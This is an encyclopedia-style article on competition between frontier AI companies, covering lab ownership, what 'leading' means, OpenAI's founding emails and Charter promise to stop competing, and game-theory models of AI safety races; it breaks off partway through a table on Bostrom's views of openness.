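# Competition between frontier AI companies: forecasts, closed models, profit and who leads

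## The companies, and what it means for one to lead

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most are American and a few are Chinese. Several say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Each company watches the others, and for more than a decade philosophers, economists and the companies themselves have argued over whether this makes them all develop AI faster, and who is harmed if it does.

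Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their best models are called frontier models. The frontier advances, so a company can fall behind it without getting worse.

### Why a frontier model costs so much

Most frontier models are large language models, programs that take in text (often images too) and produce text, computer code or actions in reply. Each model contains a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, has it predict the next piece, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction comes out slightly better next time. After repeating this over an enormous body of text, the developer trains the model further on tasks with results that a computer can check, such as code that either runs or fails. The model's abilities emerge from the weights and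 aren't written in by hand, which is why it matters so much who holds the weights.

The amount of computation in the first stage of training grows roughly with the number of parameters in use multiplied by the amount of text, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. In 2018 OpenAI trained GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, in a month on eight graphics processors. V4-Pro, released in 2026 by DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a reputation for thrift, has 1.6 trillion parameters. That is more than thirteen thousand times as many, though V4-Pro uses only some of them at a time.

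Frontier AI companies need vast numbers of specialised chips, and buildings with enough electricity to run them. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to lease about 460 megawatts of computing capacity in West Virginia, in a deal reportedly worth around $45 billion. That helps explain why it sold shares to the public in November. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion from a private sale. The company was still making a loss and already had $6.2 billion of debt, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

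The companies also compete for people. In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to run Meta's AI work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly offered individual researchers as much as $100 million. The shortage seems to be more of experience than of staff, since DeepSeek has about 400 employees, compared with 5,300 at Anthropic.

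### Who they are

The main developers as of December 2026 are listed below. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

| Developer | Founded | Legal form | Owner | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Public benefit corporation, unlisted | Employees and investors; Microsoft and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation each hold a little under a quarter | Closed |
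| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 | Public and private shareholders | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Subsidiary of a listed company | Alphabet, the parent of Google | Closed |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2013, as Facebook's AI lab | Division of a listed company | Meta's shareholders | Closed |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI) | 2023 | Subsidiary of a listed company | SpaceX | Closed |
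| DeepSeek | 2023 | Private company | Liang Wenfeng, its founder, holds the majority | Open-weight |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | For-profit company | Founders and outside investors | Open-weight |

The name of SpaceX's unit does not indicate what its models can do. Elon Musk, who founded both companies, changed it in October 2026 after President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". In the table, Moonshot AI represents a wider field of Chinese companies. Investors nicknamed it and five other start-ups the "AI tigers".

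Share ownership can be a poor guide to who controls a company. Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq, but a special class of stock gives seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes, The Korea Times reported, while a separate trust can choose most of the board. Zuckerberg owns under 14% of Meta but casts about 61% of its votes. Liang's stake in DeepSeek fell during 2026 but was still 67.4%, according to registry filings cited in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The aims of these few people matter because they could decide whether any of the three companies speeds up or slows down.

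Some of the companies also own shares in their competitors or supply them with computing power, so they may gain from a competitor's success. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and in November both Microsoft and Alphabet bought Anthropic shares. Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Google's chips, and in May 2026 it agreed to use a data centre belonging to Musk's AI company.

### What an outsider can do with a model

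The last column of the table turns on what someone outside the company can do.

The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, so outsiders can only send the model requests and read its replies, through the developer's products or its paid interface for programmers (an API). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The developer can watch for misuse, change the model overnight or switch it off. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after US authorities raised national security concerns, and ordinary users did not get them back until July.

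Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Outsiders can then run it on their own machines, study its internals, and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded. How useful this access is depends on the model's size and licence. Meta advertised Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, for use on personal computers, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs a room of servers to run. Both companies released these models under permissive licences. Meta's earlier Llama models came with more conditions, and the first version went only to researchers who applied for it.

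A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its parameters, so an outsider could check what went into it and, with enough chips, rebuild it from scratch. DeepSeek licenses its models' parameters but does not release the training data, though writers often call the models "open source". None of the developers in the table makes its best model fully open.

### Four things that "leading" can mean

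A lead is how far one developer is ahead on a stated measure, given in months where possible. Suppose Company A scores 60 on a test in March and Company B first scores 60 in June. A's lead on that test was three months. Months are more useful than points because a five-point gap could take a week or a year to close. But nobody can know the full length of the lead until B catches up. Before then, the time since March is only a minimum.

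People who say a company is "ahead" may mean any of four things.

The most common meaning of "lead" is having the best released model, the one that a customer can use today. Outsiders can test released models, so most published rankings compare them. Most of the companies' boasts are about released models too. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* calls its own model, GPT-6 Astra, "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" ("aligned" means, roughly, that the model does what its makers intend).

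Leading may also mean having the best unreleased model. Developers finish models before they sell them, and some they never sell. Anthropic completed the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. A ranking of companies by their products that winter would have left Anthropic out. Companies still have unreleased models. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of claimed solutions to open mathematical problems, produced by a model it had not released. Outsiders can see such a model's work only when the company chooses to show it, so nobody can rank the labs on this measure with much confidence.

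When investors say a company leads, they more often mean that it has the most users or revenue. A model can lead on these measures because it is cheap, came out early, or comes bundled with software that people already have.

Finally, a company can lead by being in the best position to reach AGI first. We can only forecast which company that is. It depends on chips, money and staff, and on how much a company's current models can help build the next ones. There is some evidence of such help at OpenAI. InfoCity reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. If that help is large, a small lead could keep growing. But OpenAI rated the model on its own scale, so the rating can't be used to rank OpenAI against other companies. Intentions also matter. Jiang (2026), in *How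 DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors he remained committed to AGI, and a founder who means that may give up sales for research.

In November 2026 the four measures favoured different companies, so OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and SpaceX could each truthfully claim to be winning. OpenAI had a fair claim to the best released model, because GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on several tests. DeepSeek's inexpensive V4.1 Flash was the most heavily used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many developers' models. ChatGPT was far ahead among the general public, so the leader in users depends on which users are counted. Anthropic sold Mythos, a less restricted version of Fable, only to approved organisations, and no public ranking could compare whatever else the labs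 had in-house. SpaceX had the largest cluster of chips.

The goal, AGI, is also vaguely defined. OpenAI describes it on its research pages as "a system that can solve human-level problems", which leaves open how many problems and which kinds. A chess program solves one kind. Under a loose reading, several companies may have already built AGI, while the stricter standard of most intellectual work would require evidence across many occupations. The definition has also mattered financially. Under a 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until it reached AGI, which a panel of experts would have to confirm. The two companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026.

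The same care applies to a timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. "AGI by 2030" is too vague to be a useful timeline, because two people can agree on it and expect different capabilities. Someone can also be sure that AGI is close and have no idea which company will build it.

### Competing and racing

Competition between frontier AI companies mostly looks like competition in any other trade. Between 22 September and 4 November 2026, OpenAI listed five product launches, about one every nine days. Most offered existing abilities faster, more cheaply or to more people. OpenAI advertised one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. Customers benefit from this, and a lower price does not in itself make a model more dangerous.

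A company races when it develops AI faster, or with less safety work, than it would choose to if its rivals were not a threat. Racing is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the same company would do without that threat.

The best evidence that one lab is reacting to another would be plans written before the rival moved, the amount of testing actually done, and the reasons managers gave one another at the time. If a lab plans eight weeks of safety testing but launches after three, following a rival's announcement of a stronger model, its internal records may show that it launched early because of the announcement. That evidence is about as clear as it can be. Without the records, an outsider sees only an early launch, which may have happened because the tests went well. Launch dates alone are weak evidence, because two labs that receive the same new chips in the same month, or read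 the same research paper, may release models within days of each other without either reacting to the other.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, as part of an effort to speed up its AI work after the launch of ChatGPT. That looks like racing, and it may have been, but Google's managers had also learned from ChatGPT's success that a very large number of people wanted a chatbot. A company that discovers a big market will hurry to enter it even if the firm that found the market goes bankrupt. One way to separate fear of a rival from interest in the market is to look at what a company does when its rival stumbles or pauses. If fear of the rival was driving the company, it should slow down. The test is imperfect, since a company might instead use the pause to get further ahead.

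A company's owners can also push it to rush. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of a stock market listing may cloud safety decisions that could hurt Anthropic's share price, such as delaying a risky model. A monopolist with impatient shareholders would face the same pressure, so a rushed launch doesn't by itself show that a company is racing its rivals.

On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic has delayed a release before. It held Claude back in 2022, citing the need for more safety testing and a wish not to start a dangerous race, but it was then a young start-up with no product on sale. Keeping the promise will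 be harder when Anthropic has doubts about a finished model while a competitor is selling a better one. If it then delayed long enough to lose customers, that would be strong evidence that it was keeping its promise, whereas launching on schedule with the tests half done would be evidence that it wasn't.

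## 2010 to 2018: OpenAI is founded to compete with Google

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2015, DeepMind was the leading AI company and the only major one explicitly trying to build AGI, according to *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter about OpenAI's later restructuring. DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons OpenAI was founded, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

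Outsiders know more about why OpenAI was founded than they do for most companies, because its founders fell out. Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company in 2024, and the two sides published emails and text messages going back to 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order.

Both sides chose what to publish with a court case in mind. Sam Altman's original proposal for the laboratory became public as an exhibit to Musk's complaint. OpenAI released its first batch of emails in March 2024, in a post announcing that it would ask the court to dismiss all of Musk's claims. It released a second batch that December under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). The founders wrote the messages years before the lawsuit, so the messages are still good evidence of what they told one another. They are worse evidence of what the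 founders talked about most, because each side published only a selection and much of the bargaining happened in meetings and on the phone.

### Altman's case for a second laboratory

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

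Altman's argument relies on the forecasts that advanced AI will come whatever anyone does and that Google will probably build it first if nobody else tries. If both are right, a second laboratory can't cause AI to be built, but it could change who builds it and when. It may put the technology in better hands. It could also make Google's managers hurry to beat a serious rival, so that AI arrives sooner and with less preparation. Altman's email did not consider this risk, and without it, starting another laboratory seems to have almost no downside. Anyone who distrusts the leading company can make the same argument, and a Google manager who distrusted Altman could have used it against OpenAI.

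In June Altman sent a fuller plan, and Musk agreed to all of it. Altman wanted the laboratory to build general AI before anyone else did and to use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. Altman had also been planning a public letter on regulation, which under the plan he would hold back until the laboratory was under way.

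Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk told them to announce $1 billion at the launch, because the smaller figure would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He promised to cover whatever others didn't give. By OpenAI's count, he eventually gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that didn't need to make money for investors and intended to spread its technology widely. That morning Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team, and asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later wrote that the founding team had each received an extra $100,000 the day after the launch, on top of an original offer of $175,000. Because the original offer, the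 expected counteroffers and the raise are all documented in writing, there is little doubt that OpenAI was reacting to DeepMind. However, higher salaries don't by themselves mean faster development or less safety work, and Altman was only reporting what he had heard about DeepMind.

### Open for the time being

Three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from someone whose name is redacted in the published copy. The writer argued that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous.

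Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had come from Google, replied on 2 January 2016. He explained that the worry was a hard takeoff, in which an AI system improves so quickly that people have no time to respond. He argued that if this happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that publishes everything helps unscrupulous people with a great deal of hardware, who can use the research and skip the safety work. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the short term, he still wanted to share everything to help with recruitment.

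OpenAI therefore went on publishing, but its founders already expected to stop. They were partly open about this. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that it was for now, but might later hold back something dangerous. Neither he nor Sutskever explained how OpenAI would know that AI was close enough to change the policy, so that decision would also depend on a forecast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom soon wrote at length about the separate question of whether openness makes AI safer.

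Sutskever's message was about an unscrupulous latecomer, but Google was the main competitor for the people OpenAI hoped to recruit. In February 2016 Brockman reported that Ian Goodfellow, a researcher he wanted to hire, was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google. OpenAI's standard offer was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Musk told Brockman to offer more, writing that otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

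Musk put the risk of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" within two or three years at probably above 10%, though perhaps not above 50%. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. DeepMind did not build AGI by 2019, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast of something over 10%. His rule about overestimating is more worrying, because if every laboratory followed it, each would think its rivals were closer to AGI than they were and would hurry to keep up.

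### The 2017 dispute over control

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that ideas mattered more than huge clusters of computers. By June 2017 he was much more worried about hardware. Researchers could now spread one experiment across hundreds of chips, and he thought a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. A month later, when OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs), he estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000. He did not explain how he reached that figure, but even if it was ten times too high, OpenAI was far behind.

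Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible and wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras. He was now proposing that OpenAI dominate in hardware, although its founders had set out to keep one company from dominating AI.

His forecasts made the matter look urgent. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm, and that researchers would find that algorithm within another two to four years. He expected the hardware to cost less than $10 billion, which is less than a quarter of the reported value of Anthropic's lease in West Virginia.

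A nonprofit could not easily raise even the smaller sum. During the summer, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever came to favour a for-profit company. Musk suggested that China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 might be "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a path in which OpenAI would change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018 and then, at some unknown date, become a government project.

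The founders could not agree on who would control the company. According to Brockman's messages at the time, Musk insisted on 50 to 60% of the shares. He proposed to appoint four directors and give the other founders three seats. The commentary in OpenAI's December 2024 post quotes Musk as writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". It leaves out the end of his sentence, "but this will change quickly", and his description of a later board of perhaps 16 people on which he would have a quarter of the influence. The post includes the full email further down.

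On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that nearly accepting these terms had been a mistake. They said they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it would therefore be wrong to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered a great deal to him. They doubted Altman too, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the thought of a financial return in two or three years had influenced their own decisions.

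Musk ended the talks within minutes and refused to keep funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the moment. It still had far fewer chips than Google and no agreed way to pay for more.

### Musk gives OpenAI no chance

On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, while each of the top universities had submitted 20 to 30. Karpathy called the count an imperfect measure because companies differ in how much they care about publishing. Less than an hour later, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

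Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers, which is a fair objection to the chart. Karpathy then made a stronger argument about money. DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 had been around $250 million, not counting computing, and its parent company had made a profit of about $20 billion. He argued that OpenAI couldn't keep up by spending donations, and that publishing its research would make things worse, because Google could copy the advances and run them on far more hardware. Karpathy's reason for becoming less open was therefore that openness helped the leading company, whereas Sutskever's had been safety.

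Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for the research out of car sales. Musk agreed, calling Tesla the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". By OpenAI's account, its team did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February. Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to change course, but he was less pessimistic than Musk about how it was doing, and thought its major demonstrations compared well with DeepMind's. He wanted to expand it with money from outside investors and donors, but Musk doubted that it could raise enough without Tesla.

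In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He added that it needed billions of dollars a year "immediately". OpenAI now has a fair claim to the best released model, but this does not disprove Musk's forecast, because in March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company through which it could raise billions from investors. Nobody can know how the old nonprofit would have done on donations alone. Musk was wrong, though, that only Tesla could provide enough money.

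The rivalry seems to have affected how OpenAI saw even cooperative projects. In his January 2018 reply, Brockman wrote that Hassabis had originally created the Partnership on AI, a joint industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". The remark appears in *OpenAI Email Archives* but is missing from the copy of the email in OpenAI's December 2024 post. Because it is a competitor's accusation, it is weak evidence of what Hassabis intended.

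### A promise to stop competing

In his reply to Musk, Brockman also warned against racing. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. Less than three months later, the company publicly promised a version of this.

OpenAI first published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In it, OpenAI warned that the late stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Writers often call this the stop-and-assist clause. The offer is unusual for a company because OpenAI would be helping a rival at the moment when winning looked most valuable.

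OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger. Success means building AGI, which the Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The draft that Altman sent Musk a week before publication ended this definition with "economically-valuable creative work", and removing "creative" extended it to ordinary jobs as well.

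The Charter does not specify who decides when a rival has reached this point. In practice OpenAI would have to decide, and so would be judging whether to give up its own chance of winning. Its later agreement with Microsoft was stricter in this respect because it left the judgement about AGI to an expert panel.

The promise is useful only before anyone has built AGI, so whether it applies has to depend on a forecast. Suppose OpenAI's staff give a rival a 40% chance of building AGI within two years, while the rival's own staff say 60%. Only the rival's estimate meets the example trigger. Nobody can settle the disagreement by looking at the rival's current model, and after two years it may be too late to help.

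A chance above 50% would not be enough either, because the rival must also get close before OpenAI does. If two laboratories each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI believed it was a month ahead, it could keep competing without breaking its word. The rival, believing the same about itself, would keep competing too. The clause therefore works best when one careful project is so far ahead that even its competitors admit it, and worst when two laboratories are nearly level, which is when a race would be hardest to slow down.

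OpenAI would also have to trust the leader, which in 2018 was clearly DeepMind. Only months earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create a dictatorship. If they still thought so, they would probably have refused to assist the laboratory most likely to come close first.

### Whether anyone has used it

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the promise, but the company kept referring to it. When it announced the capped-profit company in 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it cited the clause as one way it had tried to give itself good incentives.

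In April 2025 Hedley and colleagues, a group that included former OpenAI employees, came close to arguing that OpenAI should act on its Charter's promise to assist a rival. OpenAI mainly argued that it had to restructure to compete for investment and staff. The signatories thought it might also argue that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI before a Chinese company did. They responded that OpenAI was not the only American company at the frontier, and that if an American victory was what mattered, it could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government. They called this scenario related to the Charter's and did not claim that any rival had met the Charter's conditions. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to make sure that OpenAI kept its promise, and to find out whether it considered the other frontier companies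 unfit to build AGI. The second request matters because, until OpenAI says which rivals it would trust, it can always answer that the leader isn't safe enough.

The same letter quotes Altman's January 2025 prediction that someone would probably develop AGI "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. This was a better-than-even forecast, but it covered four years and any developer. To meet the Charter's example, Altman would have had to give a particular competitor those odds of developing AGI within two years.

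In April 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles that left out the promise. In that statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Under that wording, OpenAI might pause alongside a rival, but it has no duty to let the rival win. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. This may be right about the company's intentions, but Altman did not withdraw the promise, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. In *Our principles*, Altman also said he would be open about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but he did not mention that the Charter's promise was missing.

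A claim to have already built AGI would make the clause irrelevant, because no rival could then get there first. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there", according to Axios reporting cited in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The newsletter objected that OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the Charter's definition, and had left OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks out of the launch materials. The objection is sound, because Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and meeting the Charter's standard would require evidence from most kinds of paid work.

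On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a different way to avoid a dangerous race. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They did not mention the promise to stop and assist. Under common limits, no company would have to let another win, but all of them would have to agree on the limits and believe that the others were keeping to them.

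## 2013 to 2019: The first theories of racing and of openness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI and can get there sooner by taking fewer precautions. OpenAI, founded two years later, warned about this kind of race in its Charter. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, published the model as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* printed it in 2016.

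### Why a small lead is dangerous

In the model, each team has a capability, c, for building AI and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose s = 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome because those teams never finish their AIs.

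A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival building a safe AI first. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins. For a team with e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but Armstrong and colleagues left that case out.

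Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader's capability is higher by D. The follower can still win by being less careful. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has to go slightly below s − D to overtake. Winning would then be worth about s − D to the follower, since that is its chance of building an AI that works. Letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e) × s. So the follower will overtake if

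s − D > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore hold its lead only if its safety is no higher than D/e. It has no reason to be less careful than that, so it chooses s = D/e, and the probability of disaster is 1 − D/e. If D is at least as large as e, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the probability of disaster drops to 20%. Only the teams' feelings about losing have changed, not their abilities.

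Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, obtained the same formula as a special case of a broader model. They also found that the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. In the 60% example, the follower's safety is 0.2, which makes its score equal to the leader's. The leader would then lose if it added any precautions.

A lead can be converted into time, because dropping every precaution adds exactly 1 to a team's score. If doing that would save a team ten months, a lead of 0.2 is worth two months. With enmity at 0.5, the leader would need to be five months ahead to be completely safe.

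In the model, two equally capable teams take no precautions, so disaster is certain and both get a payoff of zero. With enmity at 0.5, each could have expected 0.75 if both had been completely safe and left the winner to chance. But at any shared level of safety above zero, either team could win outright by being slightly less careful, just as shops in a price war undercut one another until there is no profit left.

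OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause in effect promised almost no enmity towards a careful rival. If enmity is 0, the follower gains nothing by overtaking, and the leader can be completely safe however small its lead. But the founders' fear of a DeepMind dictatorship implies an enmity close to 1 or even higher. Musk's advice to overestimate competitors also seems risky. If both teams believe that a lead of 0.4 is only 0.1, then with enmity at 0.5 the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

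These results depend on strong assumptions. The race has one finish line and one prize, and the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Only the winner can cause a disaster, every precaution slows a team down, and the teams make no agreements. Frontier labs fit these assumptions only in part, because several sell powerful models at the same time and any of those models could do harm. The percentages are therefore useless as forecasts. The more useful lesson is that a leader's caution depends on how close the next team is and how much each would hate to lose.

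### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, to find the risk before anyone knows how strong the teams are. The smaller µ is, the less the teams tend to differ in capability, and the more easily skimping on safety can decide the race. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for three levels of knowledge.

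| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, this is because the leader tends to have a smaller lead. The average gap between the best two teams falls from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth of µ with five. Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take big risks and the winner among five teams is unlikely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5, five teams become slightly safer than two once µ is above about 3.8.

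The risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting a corner would win it the race or ruin a win it would have had anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

Their abstract goes further and claims that danger rises the more teams know about one another. In the last row of the table, however, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when the teams learn each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer if enmity and µ are both low.

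Emery-Xu and colleagues found a more serious limit to the claim. Their model is about states racing to build a dangerous military technology, though its structure would suit companies as well. They objected to the assumption that the higher score always wins, because research also involves luck. In their version, a team's chance of winning depends on how far its score is ahead and on a number, m, that they call decisiveness. For two teams with scores k₁ and k₂,

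probability that team 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

A team ahead by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 62% if m is 5 and more than 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

Revealing capabilities now has two opposite effects. If the gap proves large, the follower sees that cutting corners probably won't help, and both sides can take more care. If it proves small, both cut safety drastically, because a little extra speed may decide the race. Secrecy is safer when decisiveness is high, because the danger from close races then outweighs the calming effect of large gaps. In one simulation with enmity at 0.9, this was true above a decisiveness of about 6, and below that the calming effect was larger.

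They illustrated both effects with Cold War history. Before the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States had underestimated the Soviet programme and was in no hurry with its own. The launch showed that the two countries were close. President Eisenhower made the American programme a priority again, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

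The missile race shows what can happen without reliable information. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that honest disclosure might have prevented a dangerous build-up. But the case can also be read as evidence against the theory, because Americans raced when they thought they were far behind, and the theory predicts that a country that expects to lose won't do that. A few chosen cases can help explain the theory but can't test it.

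Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in another model of rival states, set out in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a wider gap lowers the risk when the rivalry is mild but raises it when the rivalry is bitter.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause harm. If the loser can cause harm too, teams take fewer precautions, because each team's safety depends partly on its rival's care and it gains less from its own. This version seems closer to the situation of frontier labs, since a company that ranks second can still release a model.

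Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one and when a race is nearly over. They point out that physicists in several countries kept publishing about nuclear fission while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Once the path was clearer, secrecy and spending rose. A false belief that the path is clear could have the same effect, so they warn that hype about rapid and certain progress may add to the danger. A confident forecast about AGI could therefore make a race worse even if it is wrong.

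Public rankings constantly reveal what AI models can do. On this theory, a ranking with one company far ahead should calm the others, while a ranking with three companies almost level should alarm them. But Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that what the teams know is fixed, whereas real companies choose what to reveal and can keep quiet about poor results.

### Bostrom on what to share

The founders of OpenAI had argued over whether to publish their research. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered the same question from the point of view of the whole world. He thought that because a developer can share some things and keep others, it was a mistake to ask whether AI development should be open or closed, and he drew separate conclusions for each kind of openness.

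| What a developer shares | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, probably harmful close to advanced AI |
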